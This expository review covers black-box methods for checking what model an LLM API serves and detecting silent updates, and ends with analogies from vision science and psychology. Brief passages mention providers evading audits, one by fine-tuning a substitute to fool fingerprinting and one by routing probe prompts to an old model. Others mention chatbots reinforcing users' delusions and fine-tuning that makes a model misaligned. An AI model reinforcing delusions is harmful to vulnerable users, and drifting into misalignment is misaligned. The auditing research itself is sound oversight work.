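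A share like 48% could mean that a gateway mixes models or that its settings make the real one harder to recognize. Lin and colleagues looked for other signs at a gateway with low shares for several models. Its "GPT-4o" also had trouble recalling the identity it was given at the start of a long conversation and a preference the user had stated. It passed one of five checks near the end, while the official model passed all five. The gateway could be serving a weaker model or silently dropping earlier messages to save money.

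All these classifiers are built on the assumption that the provider hasn't made the substitute imitate another model. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, another team has shown that a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to fool a fingerprinting audit.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of kinship

It is sometimes useful to know how two models are related, and shared errors can be better evidence of this than shared correct answers. If two models both correctly give 1810 as the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, they may just have been trained on the same encyclopedia. If both give 1836, the match is harder to explain as coincidence, because there are hundreds of wrong years they could have given.

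Li measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions about obscure facts. Models built from the same pretrained weights had a similarity of at least 0.30. Models trained independently scored below 0.10, even when they knew many of the same facts.

By this measure, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are closely related, as are DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are not, and neither are Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Li takes this as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic retrained those models, despite the small change in version number.

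The reasoning is persuasive, but the conclusions about closed models are still inferred from a threshold. Two developers' models could also make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same faulty web page or on each other's outputs. Cautious models like Claude are harder to compare, because a model that declines to answer makes few mistakes. Comparing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would be a useful test, since Anthropic has confirmed that they have the same weights.

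Ordinary text can also indicate which models are related. Gao's team measured the distances between the outputs of 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually closer together than models of the same size. The similarity therefore seems to come mostly from training data and methods.

### What a cooperative provider can add

Text-based tests need many answers because sampling is random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that randomness by having the provider and the customer agree on a seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce those numbers, so the customer can predict almost exactly which tokens the real model would have chosen.

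Many systems sample by adding a random number g to each logit and taking the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

where T is the temperature. In the "Paris" example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives 0.2 for "Paris", 1.5 for "a" and −0.4 for "located". The totals are 2.2, 2.5 and −0.4, so the model should choose "a". If the provider returns "Paris", it falls short by 0.3. If it returns "located", it falls short by 2.9, which is much harder to excuse.

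Even an honest provider can show small shortfalls, because chips and software round numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always picked the most likely token. In their own tests with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens still matched. They average the shortfalls over many tokens and compare that average with the one from honest setups.

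With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit quantization from honest service almost perfectly, at no extra cost to the provider. It can also reveal a wrong temperature or a software bug. Small changes are harder to detect when the provider and customer use different chips. For one mixture-of-experts model, the difference between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.1 was difficult to separate from hardware effects.

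If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, a customer can detect 4-bit quantization from just two tokens. But the record shows only that the model could have processed the text. A dishonest provider could generate the text some other way, then run the real model over it and send valid activations.

A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would make cheating harder. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes more than 13 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and generating text takes one forward pass per token.

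Customers can check an open-weight model today without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, and comparing the returned tokens with the output of their own copy. For a closed model, a shared seed isn't enough, because someone still has to run the real weights. The developer would have to give the weights to an auditor or let the auditor run the check on the developer's machines.

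## Can users detect an unannounced update?

A customer can detect an update by comparing an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Unlike identifying a model, this doesn't require an outside reference such as a trusted copy, so it works for closed models too, as long as someone started collecting answers before the change.

Companies that build products on an API have good reason to check for unannounced updates. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that these updates can break an application's functions, output format or safety constraints. If the provider changes the model behind a name, researchers can't repeat their experiments and earlier safety tests go out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a provider describes in its compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

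Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, while testing how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 14 simulated conversations with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest endpoint in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August benchmark of the same endpoint. In August, harmful behaviors (such as reinforcing a delusion) outnumbered helpful ones (such as pushing back) by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviors outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio. The results for chatgpt-4o-latest hardly changed, so a difference in the test setup probably wasn't the cause. The word "latest" in the endpoint's name indicates that the model may change, but not when or how.

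### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the researchers asked whether a number was prime, at first using only prime numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

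*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, objected that every number in the original test was prime. It reported a further test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It argued that the model's behavior had changed but there was no evidence of lost capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while companies regularly adjust its behavior through fine-tuning.

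Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the new set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Always answering "prime" would score only 50%, but GPT-4 could have reached 84% just by looking at the last digit. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A model that rejected those and called everything else prime would get all the primes and two thirds of the composites right, for a score of about 84%. The examples Chen and colleagues printed fit this explanation. The March version correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, but wrote that 4,323 isn't divisible by 3, which it is. The critics had excluded composites with small factors, so the shortcut wouldn't have worked on their numbers.

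GPT-4's behavior did change, though. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version didn't follow the instruction to think step by step. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that such a change can break a product even if the model still has the underlying ability.

The study didn't detect an unannounced update. OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate, dated snapshots, so users already knew they were different.

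### Reading the type of update from the logits

Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a customer with complete logprobs could work out what kind of update a provider had made. The scheme relies on the model image, which stays the same under a new system prompt but usually moves when the final layer changes. This gives four cases:

| Logits for a fixed prompt | Model image | Suggested explanation |
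|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the final layer alone |
| Different | Different in a few directions | LoRA update to the final layer |
| Different | Different throughout | Full fine-tuning |

As the tests on Gemma showed, LoRA on the final layer adds at most r directions to the old image, where r is a small number that the developer chooses. If L and L′ are tables of complete outputs from before and after the update, then

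$$\mathrm{rank}\,[\,L \;\; L'\,] \le d + r$$

In the four-token model, which has a width of 2, an update with r = 1 can raise the rank to at most 3, whereas an unrelated model would normally raise it to 4. For a width of 4,096 and r = 16, the limit is 4,112, compared with 8,192 for an unrelated model of the same width. A customer who already had the old image would need only a few dozen new outputs, because the update can add at most 16 new directions.

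Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated only the last of these cases, using their Pythia checkpoints. They proposed detecting LoRA updates but left the method to future work. Yang and Wu covered much of what remained in experiments on Gemma, but they knew what they had changed. Neither team diagnosed an unknown update to a commercial model.

The explanations in the table aren't the only possible ones. Developers often apply LoRA to the attention layers alone, which would look the same as a new system prompt. A completely different model would give a new image, and so would rounding the final layer's weights to fewer bits. The first row is hard to use because a live API rarely returns exactly the same logits twice.

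### Why logprobs fluctuate and how averaging helps

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which a chip adds up numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different result. Two identical requests may also reach different chips. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" repeatedly for two weeks, each token's logprob moved around a steady average (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

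Their method compares these averages. It sends "x", asks for a single token with the top logprobs, and repeats this several times (ten in the main tests) in each of two periods. If āᵢ is the average logprob of token i in the first period and āᵢ′ is its average in the second, the distance between the periods is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\bar{a}_i - \bar{a}_i'\,\right|$$

where n is the number of tokens that appeared in any of the lists. If a token is missing from one list, the method gives it that list's lowest logprob. As in Gao's test, randomly reshuffling the answers shows how large S would be by chance.

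Suppose an update to the model in the "Paris" example changes the probabilities from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 64.5%, 25.5% and 10.0%. The average logprobs move from −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 to −0.44, −1.37 and −2.30, so S is about 0.06. Averaging ten readings cuts the random error by a factor of about three, which would be enough to reveal this shift if single readings varied by a few hundredths. A customer who saw only sampled words would need roughly 4,500 answers from before the update and as many from after it to notice that "Paris" had become two percentage points less likely.

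To measure how small a change the method can detect, the team built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes an open model and makes 58 altered versions. Some have had between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning, each on a single conversation. In others, the team deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. The results for five models of up to 8 billion parameters were:

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
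|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao's test | 0.670 | $146 |

The score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for the original, so guessing would score 0.5. The saving is about 1,000-fold compared with Gao's test and more than about 2,000-fold compared with the algebra questions.

The new method's overall lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the method was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Gao's test needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA updates were difficult for every method to detect, which isn't surprising, since a LoRA step in one Qwen model moved the weights about 3,000 times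 less than an ordinary step did.

### Changes on live endpoints

The team also checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable.

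These figures probably leave out many small updates. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S was above 1 and far outside the endpoint's usual range. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, much more than in the "Paris" example. The method's sensitivity to one step of fine-tuning was therefore shown only on the team's own machines, with simulated traffic.

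Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the team asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 may have been trivial. At a Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens.

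The method's main limitation is that it needs logprobs, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes checks that need only one token more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide an update could recognize the prompt "x" and keep sending it to the old model.

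### Detecting updates without logprobs

Most of the same researchers solved the logprob problem a few months later. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. They call these border inputs, and their method B3IT. At temperature T, the odds between tokens a and b are

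$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{(\ell_a - \ell_b)/T}$$

If the two logits are equal, each token appears half the time. If an update then raises one of them by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 1 become 1.01 to 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, so one of the tokens almost never appears. With an ordinary prompt, whose top two logits might be 1 apart, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature because the model still picks the leading token every time.

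Rounding and fluctuations in a live service make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find ties, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. With only three samples, an unchanged prompt split evenly between two tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so the method has to combine results from several prompts.

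On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Gao's test cost $67 to reach 0.88, even when adapted to temperature zero. Log Probability Tracking is still cheaper for endpoints that return logprobs.

The team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, which is about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, though the endpoints and criteria differed.

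One of the eight has a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI wrote in its changelog that it would redirect requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Customers who read the changelog would have known, but an application that kept using the old name would have received the new model's answers with no error message.

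A real update can move the border, so the customer may need to find new prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this search by sending every endpoint the same fixed set of ordinary-language prompts.

Hidden reasoning is a harder obstacle. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's chain of thought, because the customer couldn't see the first token the model produced. GPT-6 Astra also hides its chain of thought and returns no logprobs, so neither method can run on it as designed.

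### Telling a fault from a new model

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had become worse or inconsistent, and some outputs contained odd characters or broken code. Anthropic found three faults in the systems that serve its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists them: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs were corrupt, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that running Claude on three hardware platforms made the service harder to manage.

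In its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said that one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 lasted from August 5 to September 4 and that its impact grew from August 29. At the peak, faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs, and denied that it ever intentionally degrades its models. Users were right that something had changed, even though Anthropic had not released a new model under the old name.

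Outputs alone couldn't have established this. The odd characters suggested a fault. So did the many unaffected requests, but a provider gradually introducing a new model also sends it only some requests. Complete logprobs, which Claude's API didn't offer, might have been misleading. If the wrong servers held the same weights in a different configuration, the logits would have changed while the image stayed the same, a pattern that Finlayson's table lists as a sign of a hidden prompt or partial fine-tuning. And if the fault was in selecting tokens after the model had computed its logits, the logprobs could have looked normal.

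An automatic monitor might have missed the faults too. B3IT sends 15 requests per check, so a check at the peak would have reached a faulty server two or three times on average. A few strange answers out of 15 would not look like the lasting shift it is designed to find.

Users noticed another decline in spring 2026, in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt that limited the length of its answers. The API wasn't affected, so someone monitoring it would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests initially failed to reproduce the problems, and one later test showed that the system prompt had lowered performance by 3%.

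### Finding out whether a change affects safety

A sensitive detector will also react to harmless changes, such as a new type of chip. To learn whether an update has made a model less safe, someone has to test its behavior, which is a noisier measurement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends starting with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so a difference measured after an update has to be larger than this to count as evidence of a change.

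Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when 75% of the advice was harmful, and changed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models behaved in steadily more misaligned ways as the harmful share grew.

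An overall safety score can hide a change too. Kaplan found that the shift was concentrated in a few types of behavior and that an average over all types would not have shown it. Chishti and Oyinloye also found that tests aimed at particular risks could reveal declines that overall scores did not show.

Kaplan's result on reasoning comes from one model with 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. But the result is a good reason to test a model both with and without reasoning after an update. Customers can't do that with GPT-6 Astra, because its reasoning is always on.

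## How does this compare with inferring brain mechanisms from behaviour?

Psychologists had only black-box access to the mind long before language models existed. They could show a person a light or a letter and record the response, but until well into the twentieth century they couldn't observe what single cells did in between. Vision scientists still made two inferences about the eye that others confirmed decades later by measuring its cells. Behavioural experiments were much less successful in a dispute about mental images, and one participant argued that no such experiment could settle it.

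### Three numbers behind every colour

In a colour-matching experiment, an observer looks at a small disc with a test light in one half and a mixture of three fixed lights, called primaries, in the other. The observer adjusts the brightness of each primary until the halves look the same. Brainard and Stockman write in *Colorimetry* that people with normal colour vision can match any test light this way, although they often have to add one primary to the test light instead of to the mixture. The experimenter records that primary as a negative amount.

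Describing a light physically takes many more numbers, 31 if its power is measured every 10 nanometres across the visible range from 400 to 700. Two lights can differ in most of these numbers and still look identical, so the eye must discard most of the information. The information that remains has three dimensions, because two primaries can't match most lights, and with four, many different mixtures would match the same light.

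Thomas Young proposed in 1802 that the eye contains three light-sensitive substances, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum. These substances are in the cones, the cells people use for daylight vision. The wavelength of a photon, the smallest unit of light, affects how likely a cone is to absorb it, but not how the cone responds once it has. A single cone therefore can't distinguish a dim light that it absorbs well from a bright light that it absorbs badly, and colour vision depends on comparing the responses of the three kinds of cone.

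Colour matching alone doesn't prove that the eye has three kinds of cone. An eye with five pigments could merge their signals into three channels, and its owner would also need three primaries to match colours. But that person's matches should change after staring at a red light, because the light would reduce the response of some pigments more than others. Brainard and Stockman report that matches stay largely the same when viewing conditions change, which favours the simpler explanation of three kinds of cone.

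Direct evidence for Young's theory came more than 150 years after he proposed it. *Visual Pigments of Single Primate Cones* (1964) describes measurements of the light absorbed by individual human and monkey cones, which fell into three types. According to the abstract, the existence of several receptor types, "possibly three", was a "commonly held belief" that had lacked direct and unequivocal evidence. MacNichol (1964), in *Retinal Mechanisms of Color Vision*, concluded that such experiments justified Young's theory.

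### What the matches leave open

Matches also add up. If light W matches X, and Y matches Z, then W and Y together match X and Z together. Researchers have tested this rule extensively, and it holds well. It means that a matrix can represent the hidden stage. If x is the list of 31 numbers that describes a light, and S is a matrix with one row of sensitivities for each kind of cone, the three cone responses are Sx. Two lights x and x′ match when

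$$Sx = Sx' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad MSx = MSx'$$

for any invertible 3 × 3 matrix M. The matches therefore determine S only up to M. Wandell (2015), a vision scientist at Stanford, states the same rule in his lecture slides.

Suppose two matching lights both produce cone responses of (5, 3, 1). A scientist wrongly believes that the first receptor measures the sum of the first two responses and the second receptor measures their difference. The scientist would calculate (8, 2, 1) for both lights, and would still predict this match and every other match correctly.

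The algebra in Brainard and Stockman's chapter is the same as that used to measure a language model's width through an API. Matching data determine the cone sensitivities S only up to an unknown invertible matrix M, as MS, just as a model's logits determine its final layer W only up to an unknown invertible matrix G, as WG. The main difference is that a language model turns a short hidden state into a long list of logits, while the eye turns a long description of a light into three numbers. An outsider can therefore find the model's width from its outputs, but an experimenter finds the eye's dimension from the inputs that people can't tell apart.

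Colour-blind observers supplied the missing evidence about M. Most theorists assumed that a dichromat, someone who needs only two primaries, lacks one kind of cone and has normal cones of the other two kinds. A person without the first kind would confuse lights that give (5, 3, 1) and (7, 3, 1). In the mistaken scientist's coordinates, these lights are (8, 2, 1) and (10, 4, 1). Their difference, (2, 2, 0), is the direction in which only the first cone's response changes. People who lack the second or third kind reveal the other two directions, and the three directions determine M apart from the scale of each cone's sensitivity.

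The matrix has nine entries. Three of them only set the scales, and a fourth is effectively zero because the short-wavelength cones don't respond to a long-wavelength red primary. That leaves five numbers to estimate. Stockman gives the version that the international standards body for colour adopted in 2006:

$$\begin{pmatrix} L \\ M \\ S \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 2.846 & 11.092 & 1 \\ 0.169 & 8.266 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.0106 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r \\ g \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

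Here r, g and b are the amounts of the three primaries that match a pure wavelength, and L, M and S are the sensitivities of the long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones at that wavelength.

The method would have given the wrong answer if colour-blind people had three altered cones instead of two normal ones. Geneticists have since sequenced the genes for the pigments, so researchers can now select observers who really lack one kind of cone. Recordings from single monkey cones provide another check. *Spectral sensitivity of cones of the monkey Macaca fascicularis* (1987) reports three types, with peak sensitivities near 430, 531 and 561 nanometres. Their responses depended on the number of photons absorbed, not on the photons' wavelength. According to Wandell, the measured cone responses predict people's colour matches quantitatively.

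The two problems differ in how much the extra evidence can settle:

| | Colour matching | Final layer of a model of width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the unknown matrix | 9 numbers | about 17 million numbers |
| Evidence that narrows it | colour-blind observers | the ellipsoid that normalization creates |
| What remains unknown | the scale of each cone's sensitivity | a rotation or reflection |

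An API customer has no equivalent of the colour-blind observer, which would be a copy of the model with one known component missing.

### Seeing a single photon

In 1942, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne published measurements of the faintest flash that people can see after their eyes have adapted to the dark. They defined the threshold as the energy at which an observer reported the flash 60% of the time. According to Reichardt's *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly*, this energy was between 54 and 148 photons at the front of the eye. Night vision relies on rods, which are cells more sensitive than cones. Most of the photons never reached a rod's pigment, because the eye reflects some light, absorbs some on the way and lets some pass through the retina. At most 5 to 14 photons were left, spread over about 500 rods.

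If 10 photons land at random on 500 rods, they hit 10 different rods about 91% of the time. If a rod needed two photons to respond, about nine flashes in ten would therefore produce no response, yet the observers saw six in ten. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a review of the experiment and its influence, estimates that the flash covered only 240 rods. Even with that figure and 14 photons, two would land on the same rod in only about a third of flashes, still too few to explain the six in ten that observers saw. So a rod must be able to respond to a single photon.

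This argument relies on the fact that light comes in whole photons, which physicists had established over the previous 40 years, and on estimates of the light lost in the eye and the number of rods. It doesn't require a theory of how the brain works.

Hecht's team also tried to explain why an observer sees a flash on one trial and misses an identical flash on the next. The number of photons that the rods absorb varies by chance from trial to trial. If the average is m and the observer needs at least n, the probability of seeing the flash is

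$$P(\text{seen}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}$$

With n = 6, an observer would see 8% of flashes that deliver 3 photons on average, 55% of those that deliver 6, and 98% of those that deliver 12. The team concluded that chance variation in the number of photons was the main reason for the inconsistent answers.

Later research confirmed the claim about rods but revised the one about observers. In the late 1970s, Baylor, Lamb and Yau recorded the electrical current of single toad rods. Very weak flashes produced either no response or a response of a fairly standard size, in the proportions expected if rods absorb photons by chance. Recordings from primate rods followed in 1984.

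The recordings also showed that rods sometimes produce signals in complete darkness that look exactly like responses to a photon. A primate rod produces one of these false signals roughly every three minutes, so a patch of 500 rods would produce about three per second. An observer who reported every signal would constantly report flashes that weren't there. Hecht's observers had apparently avoided this by waiting for a strong impression. When later researchers asked people to rate their confidence, the observers could detect flashes with a third of the energy or less, so the original thresholds had depended on the observers' caution as well as their sensitivity.

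Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, took this to its limit by sending single photons into the eye. Observers chose which of two intervals contained the photon and were right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is only just statistically significant, but a second light source gave similar results.

Scientists still disagree about what happens after the rods. One theory is that the retina passes on every photon's signal and the brain decides what counts as a flash. Another is that a threshold along the way removes weak signals along with the noise. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* describes the behavioural evidence for the first theory as circumstantial. Vision scientists are in a similar position to an API customer who has measured the unembedding matrix,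 the last stage of a model, and wants to know about the layers before it, except that the rods are the first stage of vision.

### Why mental images proved harder

People take longer to decide whether a letter R is normal or a mirror image the further it is tilted from upright, and many say they turn the letter in their minds. In the 1970s, some psychologists concluded that the mind stores something like a picture and rotates it. Others thought it stores propositions, abstract statements such as "this line meets that one at a right angle". Both sides accepted that people experience mental images but disagreed about the hidden format, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that writers often conflate the experience with the format.

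Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour couldn't show which of these theories was right. An experiment always tests a format together with a process, because a stored picture affects behaviour only when some process uses it. Anderson therefore split a theory into three operations. E turns what a person sees into an internal state, T turns one internal state into another, and D turns the final state into a response.

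In the picture theory of the letter task, E copies the letter onto a grid of filled and empty squares. T repeatedly rotates the grid by a small angle until the letter is upright. D compares the result with a stored letter and outputs "normal" or "mirror image".

In Anderson's propositional version, the internal state is a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and angles. Rotating the letter changes only the few numbers that give its orientation. If each step changes them by the same small angle as in the picture theory, both theories need the same number of steps. If the steps also take equally long, the two theories predict the same answers after the same delays.

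The general argument uses a translation f that turns each state of the first theory into a state of the second and can be reversed. The second theory's operations are then

$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}$$

and running them one after another gives

$$D^*T^*E^* = Df^{-1}\,fTf^{-1}\,fE = DTE$$

Each f cancels with an f⁻¹, just as G cancels with G⁻¹ when WG multiplies G⁻¹h. But G has to be a matrix, while f can be any reversible recoding, including one that turns pictures into sentences.

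Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Rival theories may store different amounts of information. If a propositional theory recorded that an R has a loop and a leg but not how long the leg is, nobody could reconstruct the picture from it, and an experiment with slightly altered letters could distinguish the theories. Anderson had explicitly required invertibility, and he thought pictures and propositions met this condition because a long enough list of statements can describe any picture completely. The theorem is therefore sound, but it applies only to propositional theories that keep every detail the picture theory keeps.

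Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credit because it can account for results that support images. Anderson had anticipated a version of this objection, that one theory predicted the results and the other was only adjusted to fit them. He answered that the prediction came from the format and the assumed process together, so it couldn't count in favour of the format alone. That is fair, but a theory that can be adjusted afterwards to match any rival's reaction times was still less open to disproof by those results than the rival that predicted them.

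Matching the delays is also harder than matching the answers. In the worst case, the second theory has to translate a state back, apply T and translate it forward again in the time the first theory needs for T alone. Anderson replied that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule out that speed, and that simpler versions of T* usually exist, as with the letters.

Anderson thought psychology could still make progress, because behaviour can refute a theory along with every theory equivalent to it. He also thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one format for both words and pictures or a separate one for each, but that only decisive physiological evidence could show what those formats are.

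Colour science would have faced the same difficulty if theorists had been free to combine any receptors with any later processing. The additivity of matches limited the possible recodings to 3 × 3 matrices, rather than every reversible f, and data from colour-blind observers then ruled out most of those matrices. Hecht's team could rely on the physics of light, but the imagery researchers had no independent reason to prefer one kind of process over another, so each side could adjust the process it proposed.

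The results on artificial networks follow the same pattern, in which researchers use behaviour to fill in the details of a structure they already have other reasons to accept. Rolnick and Körding could prove that outputs determine the weights of most deep ReLU networks because they assumed the hidden system was a ReLU network. Carlini's team could work out a model's width from its logits because they had good reason to believe its last step was a matrix multiplication.

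### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether direct access makes such assumptions unnecessary. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and early games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. They used a simulation that shows the state of every transistor and wire, and treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviours.

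They first disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that one of them is specifically a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

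Other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But the five such transistors that the researchers show had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Granger causality, a statistical test for which parts of the chip influence which others, correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator (both store numbers during a calculation). In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

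The researchers then summarized the activity of all the transistors with six underlying signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

The experiment was harsher than it needed to be, because the simulation was too slow to play the games and the researchers could analyse the chip only as it started them up. They note that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also warn against generalizing too readily from a chip to a brain. Still, it is hard to see why methods that failed to explain a chip with 3,510 identical switches would do better on a brain with billions of varied neurons.

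In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, published the same year, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues drew on the chip study to argue that neuroscientists had come to rely too much on recording and manipulating cells. Their biological example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists know its genome, its cell types and every connection between its neurons, but still can't fully explain how these produce its behaviour.

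Krakauer and colleagues build on a distinction by the vision scientist David Marr between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Careful behavioural experiments can suggest a procedure, which researchers can then look for in the brain. Without such experiments, researchers can easily read too much into a recording of brain activity. For example, mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same, and some researchers inferred that the watching monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything.

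Krakauer and colleagues also stress that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and that one circuit can produce several behaviours. If so, behavioural experiments can narrow down the procedure but can't identify the circuit. Anderson would add that even the procedure is in doubt unless something besides behaviour constrains it. Krakauer and colleagues accept that both kinds of evidence are needed, with behavioural work providing understanding and interventions on neurons testing what causes what.

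### Experiments on people and experiments on models

A language model is a much more convenient subject than a person. A customer can send it millions of queries, and their order doesn't matter because the model normally starts each request afresh. Tinsley and colleagues ran 30,767 trials to obtain 2,420 in which they could be sure that exactly one photon had been sent towards the eye. Those trials weren't independent, since observers seemed more likely to detect a photon if another had arrived a few seconds earlier. People also get tired, learn from practice and remember the previous question.

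A person who presses one of two buttons gives one bit of information, plus a reaction time, while an API that returns logprobs gives far more. Even when the API returns only text, the randomness comes mostly from a sampling step that researchers understand. Hecht's team, by contrast, misjudged why their observers' answers varied because they didn't know about the false signals from rods.

Researchers also know roughly how a language model is built, and they can test a method first on similar models whose weights are public, as Carlini's team did. Vision scientists could likewise study toad rods and monkey cones, but the toad recordings came 37 years after Hecht's threshold measurements. No other species offers a comparable test case for human language.

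Neuroscientists have some advantages over API customers. They can sometimes record directly from cells, and they can study people who were born without a part of the brain or have lost one. An API provider can also replace a model overnight and keep the same name, which can't happen with a brain.

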